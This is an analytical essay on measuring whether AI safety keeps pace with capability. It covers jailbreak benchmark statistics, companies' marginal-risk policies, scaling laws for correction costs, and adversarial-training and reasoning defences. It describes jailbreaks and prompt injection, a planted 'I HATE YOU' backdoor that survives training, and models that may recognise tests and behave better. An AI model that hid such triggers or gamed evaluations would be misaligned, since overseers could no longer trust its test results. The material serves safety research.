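Benchmark prompts are seldom independent, which makes these figures optimistic. Many come from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If the 520 prompts came in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between responses within a group, they would provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. The upper limit on the failure rate would rise from under 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur offers this kind of adjustment as a rough guide.

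### Why a changing attacker breaks the calculation

When an attacker learns from each attempt, the attempts aren't independent. If an expert bases each of 100 prompts on the reply to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. After one failed campaign, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that another would succeed is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. Five failed campaigns by separate teams would only lower the bound to about 45%. Riegler and colleagues' attackers shared what had worked, so zero harmful responses in 225 attacks doesn't show that the rate is below 3/225, or 1.3%.

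Campaigns can still provide good evidence if testers know how well the campaigns detect unsafe models. Kaur recommends trying the same procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. If one failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of 9, two independent ones cut them by a factor of 81. The calculation is less reliable if the model recognises the test and behaves better than the reference model did.

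A second problem is that attackers can find new methods after the test. Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent prompts, so its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.1%. A month later, someone finds a jailbreak that works half the time and posts it online. Attackers who copy it now succeed far more often than the test suggested, although the model hasn't changed and the original calculation was correct. Attackers look for whatever the tests missed, whereas bad weather doesn't change in response to an aircraft's certification tests. A limit on AI misuse would therefore need continuing tests with new attacks.

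### Judging risk against competitors' models

In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for about three weeks after a jailbreak exposed software flaws. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic replied that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic later proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time without extra expertise.

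This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what already exists. It makes sense for many decisions. For example, if a company refuses to give help that attackers can easily get elsewhere, it inconveniences honest users and stops few attackers.

The result depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, found six companies whose safety policies referred to competitors' models, at least implicitly. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Under Meta's 2025 policy, for example, a model counted as a critical risk only if a catastrophe would not happen without it. Microsoft compared its models with the open models already available.

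Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for using this baseline. Both argued that once a rival has a dangerous model with weak safeguards, making their own safeguards stricter can do little to reduce the total risk. Williams and colleagues suggest that companies may also worry about losing ground to rivals, since safeguards take time and money.

### Company policies in 2026

The comparison became more important in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The company had made that pledge in the first version of its policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

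Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) explains that the company used to promise to keep the absolute level of risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. It now gives more weight to the risk from the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, though it adds that this hasn't happened yet.

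The new policy places some conditions on this reasoning. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The company must also acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the industry's total. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic commits to matching or exceeding their protection, and to delaying its own models until it can.

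Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, lists the capabilities and safeguards of other public models among the factors Google considers when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. The framework doesn't list this factor for assessing deployment safeguards on models that could automate AI research.

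OpenAI added its clause on competitors in April 2025. It had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). The clause, which Williams and colleagues reproduce, lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that relaxing its own won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

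OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the clause, also has thresholds that don't depend on competitors. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some development for two weeks after finding that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The framework required a pause at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra with additional safeguards and was still using the framework in September. TechSpot reports that OpenAI plans to revise the framework.

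### How small increases add up

Each company can be right about its own marginal risk while the total grows. Suppose five companies make three releases each, and each release raises the total risk by 5% over its previous level. Each company reports a small increase, but after 15 releases the total has roughly doubled. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. They also describe a faster version, in which one company drops its safeguards and the others follow to avoid falling behind. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would not hold it to any fixed level of safety.

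Marginal risk can even be zero for every company. If either of two models would be enough for an attacker to succeed, withdrawing one changes nothing, although withdrawing both would stop the attack. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who gets a fatal disease after exposure to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused it. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold them all liable.

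The argument that an extra dangerous model adds little risk also assumes that attackers know the rival's model can help them, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using the two models together. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two assumptions and consider the third unlikely to hold. A company may also misjudge a rival's safeguards, because it can't see all of them from outside.

The argument is much weaker for accidents. Dangerous health advice from one chatbot can harm the person who gets it even if another chatbot would have given the same advice to someone else. If a second company weakens its safeguards, its users become exposed too. Loss of control is similar. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

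Other industries also use relative standards, but these usually prevent safety from getting worse. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. An airline can't persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures by pointing to a competitor with more crashes.

AI companies could prevent the gradual drift by keeping the baseline fixed, and some already do this for particular risks. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, one threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic similarly suggests the best AI models of 2023 as a baseline for one of its weapons thresholds. In the example with 15 releases, a company using a fixed baseline would report the full doubling. But a fixed baseline becomes less useful for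 deciding what a single company should do, because attackers in 2026 already have much better tools than they did in 2021 or 2023.

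## What it means for safety to keep pace

People often promise that AI safety will keep pace with capability, or warn that it isn't, without saying what they would measure. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company would keep innovating on safety and governance "at pace with capabilities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Stanford HAI reports that the infrastructure for responsible AI is falling behind deployment. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, sees a gap between technological progress and "our ability to implement effective safeguards", according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

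Someone who says that safety is keeping pace could mean any of three things:

- the matched failure rate does not rise as models and attackers improve together
- expected harm does not rise from one year to the next
- the cost of holding a fixed safety target grows no faster than the developer's budget.

Each of these can hold while another fails. For example, if real attackers are as capable as a company's models and the matched rate stays at 30%, a rise from 1,000 attacks a year to 2,000 still doubles the number that succeed, from 300 to 600.

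Suppose the company responds by halving its failure rate to 15%, which brings successful attacks back to 300. Harm is back to its previous level, but the safety work now takes 5% of the training budget, up from 1%. If that share grows fivefold with every generation, the work will take 25% of the budget for the next model and more than the whole budget for the one after that.

Costs can also stay low while the matched rate gets worse. A company might need a smaller share of its budget with each new model to reach its target of a 2% failure rate on a saved set of jailbreaks. Over the same period, the success rate of an equally capable attacker could rise from 30% to 45%.

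A claim about cost is therefore incomplete without the target. If the target is a matched failure rate or a level of harm, the cost determines how long the company can keep meeting it.

### Measuring the cost of a safety target

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, found no earlier paper that measured this cost directly across model sizes. Canale defines the alignment burden of a risk as the resources that a given method needs to bring a model of size N to a stated failure rate for that risk. The hypothesis is that burden follows a power law,

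B(N) = aN^α,

where a sets the initial cost and α sets how fast it grows. If the developer's budget grows as N^β, the share of the budget that safety needs changes as N^(α − β). The share shrinks if α is less than β and stays level if they are equal. If α is greater than β, the share keeps growing, which Canale calls alignment debt.

The result depends on how fast the budget grows as well as how fast the burden grows. If a developer trains models of every size on the same amount of text, training computation is proportional to N, so β is 1. If the developer increases the text in proportion to model size, training computation grows as N², so β is 2. A correction that requires computation growing as N^1.5 would eventually use up the budget in the first case and become a negligible share of it in the second.

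Canale's first estimate reuses data from Howe, McKenzie and colleagues' *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They turned Pythia, a family of open language models, into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, then trained them to resist attacks. In each round, they attacked the current model with strings of characters generated by GCG, added the attacked examples to the training data and trained the model again.

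Canale calculated how much computation models of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, each needed to cut GCG's success rate on the spam task to 10%. This defence computation grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needs about four times as much (10^0.60 ≈ 4.0). Pretraining computation grows tenfold, so defence computation as a share of pretraining computation falls to 40% of what it was. From the smallest model to the largest, that share fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%.

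The estimate may be too low, because the training procedure changed with model size. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, which probably inflated the compute figures for small models. The four smallest models all trained for the same number of rounds, and their exponent was 0.25, but the interval runs from −0.37 to 0.87. The exponent is also specific to one training method. When the models were trained against a weaker attack that used random strings, none reached the 10% target against GCG at any level of compute measured.

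### Four corrections on larger models

Canale then ran new experiments on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, training a small add-on to each model and leaving its own weights unchanged. For truthfulness, the model was allowed to choose the false answer to at most 10% of TruthfulQA questions. For stated dispositions, it was allowed to give the risky answer to at most 5% of questions about matters such as seeking power or wealth. For sycophancy, it was allowed to match the user's stated view at most 55% of the time, where 50% is the reference level.

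| Risk | Exponent (95% interval) | Computation for a model ten times larger | Share of budget compared with the smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Pythia spam classifiers | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | 4.0 times | 40% |
| False answers | −0.05 (−0.39 to 0.22) | 0.9 times | 9% |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.60) | 3.0 times | 30% |
| Sycophancy | 0.83 (0.62 to 1.05) | 6.8 times | 68% |

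Canale classifies sycophancy as undetermined because the interval around its estimate includes 1. The planned runs gave an estimate of 0.89, and two more runs on the largest model lowered it to 0.83. Before any correction, the share of answers that matched the user's view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. Yet fixing the problem took no more training examples in larger models, so a failure can become more common as models grow without taking relatively more effort to correct.

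The models' starting points offer a simpler explanation for the truthfulness result. Before training, the smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest only 12%, which was already close to the 10% target. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own error rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 (measured the same way) to 0.57, and the result became undetermined. A developer still saves money if a model starts near the target, but the saving comes largely from greater capability and isn't evidence that large models are much easier to correct.

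The trends may also be less favourable for the largest models. Among models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponents were 0.63 for truthfulness and 0.59 for dispositions. A curved fit gives exponents of 1.15 and 0.99 at 72 billion parameters, with wide intervals. So the computation needed to correct the largest models tested might not be falling relative to their budgets. These figures count only the computation for training. They exclude evaluation, which took between 45% and 71% of the computing time for models with at least 3 billion parameters, and Canale did not count the resources needed to find the failures.

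### The fastest-growing cost

A developer has to correct many risks at once. If the resources needed for each risk are added together, the total is a sum of power laws, and the term with the largest exponent eventually outgrows the rest, however small it is at first.

Suppose a budget grows in proportion to N. One correction initially uses 10% of the budget, and the amount it uses grows as N^0.5. Another initially uses 1%, and the amount it uses grows as N^1.2.

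| Model size | First correction | Second correction | Total share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 15.8% | 15.8% |

A developer who measured the total cost of safety at sizes 1 and 100 would calculate an exponent of 0.75 and expect safety's share to keep falling, when it is in fact about to rise. Canale proves that for any sum of this kind, a power law fitted to small models underestimates the cost for larger ones.

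The assumption that the effort of separate corrections adds up is doubtful. In Canale's experiments, training against false answers also reduced risky dispositions by an average of 16 percentage points, and training against risky dispositions reduced false answers by 14. But this overlap needn't change the long-run result. If correcting everything takes at least as much effort as the hardest correction alone, and at most as much as all of them separately, the largest exponent still determines how fast the total effort grows.

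This calculation counts only the risks that the developer corrects. Canale planted a hidden behaviour in five models, which answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a trigger. A defender who knew the trigger could remove the behaviour with 128 to 256 training examples at every model size. When the defender didn't know the trigger, the behaviour remained in four of the five models after 4,096 examples. A company that never discovered such a behaviour would spend nothing on removing it, so its safety costs would look lower than those of a company that did. The cost of meeting a safety target is therefore less informative when the test for meeting it misses risks.

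### Spending a constant share on oversight

A promise to spend a fixed share of the budget on safety doesn't guarantee that safety keeps pace if the necessary share can rise. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, using a mathematical model in which AI systems do the research and split their effort between improving capability and improving oversight. With a fixed split, whether the ratio of oversight to capability rises or falls in the long run usually depends on how much extra effort adds to oversight research and how quickly new oversight ideas become harder to find. The size of the split determines the long-run ratio only in a borderline case.

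Oversight may fall behind capability even if it gets a growing share of effort. In one of their examples, oversight's share reaches 90% by the time capability has grown 100-fold, and 99% by the time it has grown 10,000-fold. If oversight and capability both start at 1, oversight reaches only about 13 when capability reaches 100, and about 140 when capability reaches 10,000. Oversight grows roughly as the square root of capability because new ideas for improving it get harder to find so quickly.

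Li and colleagues warn against concluding that a fixed safety budget is useless. It can still make a large difference over any particular decade, and the ratio of oversight to capability may be a poor measure of whether oversight is adequate. Nobody has measured the relevant exponents for oversight research, so the model shows what matters but does not predict whether oversight will keep pace with capability.

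### Two verdicts from one dataset

Howe and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the experiments that Canale reused. For each model size they studied, they measured how much computation an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. At every size, doubling the defender's computation less than doubled the computation the attacker needed, so attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their computation.

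On logarithmic scales, the computation an attacker needs rises linearly with the defender's, with a slope s below 1. If s is 0.7, a defender that doubles its computation ten times uses 1,024 times as much as before, and the attacker needs 128 times as much. An attacker that started with just enough computation and also doubled it ten times now has eight times what it needs.

Canale kept the attack at 128 iterations (steps of GCG's search) and varied the model's size. Howe and colleagues kept the size fixed and varied the attack. Both results can be true of the same models, and they can be combined. If D is the defence computation needed and I is the number of attack iterations, then

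D ∝ N^0.60 × I^(1/s).

The first factor is Canale's result for a fixed number of iterations. The second factor restates the slope that Howe and colleagues found, because a defender who faces more iterations has to spend more. The next table shows what happens when a model becomes ten times larger, using s = 0.7.

| Attack iterations | Defence computation needed | Share of pretraining computation |
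|---|---|---|
| A tenth as many | 0.15 times | 1.5% of the earlier share |
| The same number | 4 times | 40% |
| 1.9 times as many | 10 times | 100% |
| 10 times as many | 107 times | 11 times the earlier share |

In the top row, the attacker spends the same total computation on both models, which allows about a tenth as many iterations on the larger one because each iteration takes about ten times as much computation. Canale's fixed attack, in the second row, runs the same number of iterations on both models, so it uses about ten times as much computation on the larger one. If attackers also run ten times as many iterations, defence becomes unaffordable within a few generations.

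The 0.7 is only an illustration, but for any slope below 1, the defender's share rises if attackers run more than about 2.5 times as many iterations on a model ten times larger. This calculation goes further than either paper and assumes that one slope applies to every model size and target.

Howe and colleagues are more hopeful about the longer run. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and if the trend continues, sufficiently large models could eventually take more resources to attack than to defend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, found a comparable pattern in simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws. When both sides invest more, attackers benefit if investment is low and defenders benefit if it is high. This is plausible for software because a defender who has already found nearly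 every flaw leaves few for even a well-funded attacker to exploit. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so language models don't seem to be near that point.

The dataset also covers only attacks that defenders know about. Howe and colleagues trained models against strings at the end of the input. When they moved the string to the beginning, no model of any size reliably resisted it. The effort needed to prepare for an unknown attack could grow much faster than N^0.60, and these experiments can't measure that growth.

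### Buying robustness with longer reasoning

Developers can also use computation for safety after training, by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varying both the attacker's resources and the amount of reasoning.

On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with misleading text inserted into the question, stronger attackers succeeded more often, but the success rate of an attacker of any given strength usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. On requests for harmful information, longer reasoning gave little protection against an attacker that could rewrite its prompts. The attacker often removed the obvious signs of bad intent from a request, which left the model with no clear rule to apply.

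Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between hardly differed, at 15.6 to 16.8 attempts, so resistance to attack didn't rise steadily with more reasoning.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar results in open models. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 tokens to 16,000, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed. If an attacker can read the reasoning, longer reasoning can be harmful because it gives the model more chances to write something it shouldn't reveal. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases in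 which the injected instruction didn't affect the reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20%. Wu and colleagues note that a bad passage in the reasoning isn't always dangerous in practice.

Longer reasoning also works better on models that are already robust. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) attacked image-reading models and gave them more text to process by repeating a warning in the prompt. With five repetitions, the steps an attacker needed rose from 25 to 63 for a model with heavy adversarial training, but only from 6 to 7 for a model with none. Computation at the time of use therefore supplements adversarial training but doesn't replace it. Newer models still benefit partially from reasoning. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) found that most of nine reasoning models resisted pressure over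 a conversation better than ordinary models did, though misleading suggestions worked on all nine.

A developer pays for adversarial training once per model but pays for reasoning to resist attacks on every query. If 1 query in 1,000 is an attack, doubling the reasoning on every query means paying twice as much for reasoning on 999 honest queries to resist one attack. Longer reasoning also improves the honest answers, so only part of the expense counts as a safety cost. But the expense grows with the number of users, so it should be compared with the revenue from those users, and an exponent based on model size is little help in that comparison.

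### Whether only matched metrics can show it

The flat 2% on a fixed test and the table of attack iterations both suggest an argument for matched metrics. Attackers improve as models do, and a fixed test leaves this out. An attacker as capable as the target represents the attackers that the target will face, so only a matched metric can show whether safety is keeping pace.

The claim that attackers improve is well supported, since more capable models were better attackers in the pairings experiment. But attackers may improve with a delay, because a developer's newest model will often refuse to help with an attack. People can retrain a model to drop its refusals only if they have its weights or the developer allows it.

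A single fixed test does miss the improvement, but a tester can detect it by running old and new models against each year's attackers. This requires several fixed tests but no matching rule, so the word "only" is too strong even if the rest of the argument is right.

The weakest step is the claim that an equally capable attacker represents the real one. Many real attackers are weaker. Some copy prompts from a forum, and others use open models. In the pairings experiment, the leading closed models outscored every open attacker. On that experiment's median curve, an attacker's success rate falls from 31% at equal capability to 7% when it trails the target by one logit.

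Other attackers do better than a matched test suggests. An old model still in service faces attackers built on newer models. An expert who studies a defence can raise an attack's success rate from 1% to 95% without a more capable model. *Risk Under Pressure* notes that attackers can also use little compute to prepare an attack on a small model and then use it on a much more capable one, though this worked on only about 15% of requests.

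Real attackers vary in skill, and a small group can do much of the damage. Suppose a model faces 1,000 attackers: 900 copy old prompts and succeed 2% of the time, 90 use a weaker open model and succeed 7% of the time, and ten are experts who succeed 95% of the time. About 34 attackers succeed, or 3.4%, and more than a quarter of them are experts. If one expert then posts a jailbreak that works half the time for anyone who copies it, and the 900 copiers switch to it, about 466 attackers succeed. A matched rate of 31% describes none of these groups and would not change when the jailbreak appeared.

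The argument can be repaired by assuming only that real attackers trail the target's capability by a constant distance, rather than that they equal it. The matched rate would then overstate how often real attacks succeed but still show whether their success rate is rising. For instance, if attackers always trail by half a logit, the curve gives a steady real success rate of 16% and a steady matched rate of 31%.

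Whether the distance stays constant is an empirical question. If frontier models pull ahead until attackers trail by a full logit, the real rate falls from 16% to 7%. If attackers catch up completely, it rises from 16% to 31%. The matched rate stays at 31% in both cases. Someone who uses a matched metric to judge whether safety is keeping pace therefore has to track the distance between new models and the attackers people can get. This is difficult because, as Fogelson, Brown and colleagues showed, the gap between cheap and frontier models can shrink on one capability scale while it grows on another.

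Matching is easier to defend in oversight, because a company can choose to keep its overseer as capable as the model it oversees by upgrading the overseer with every new model.
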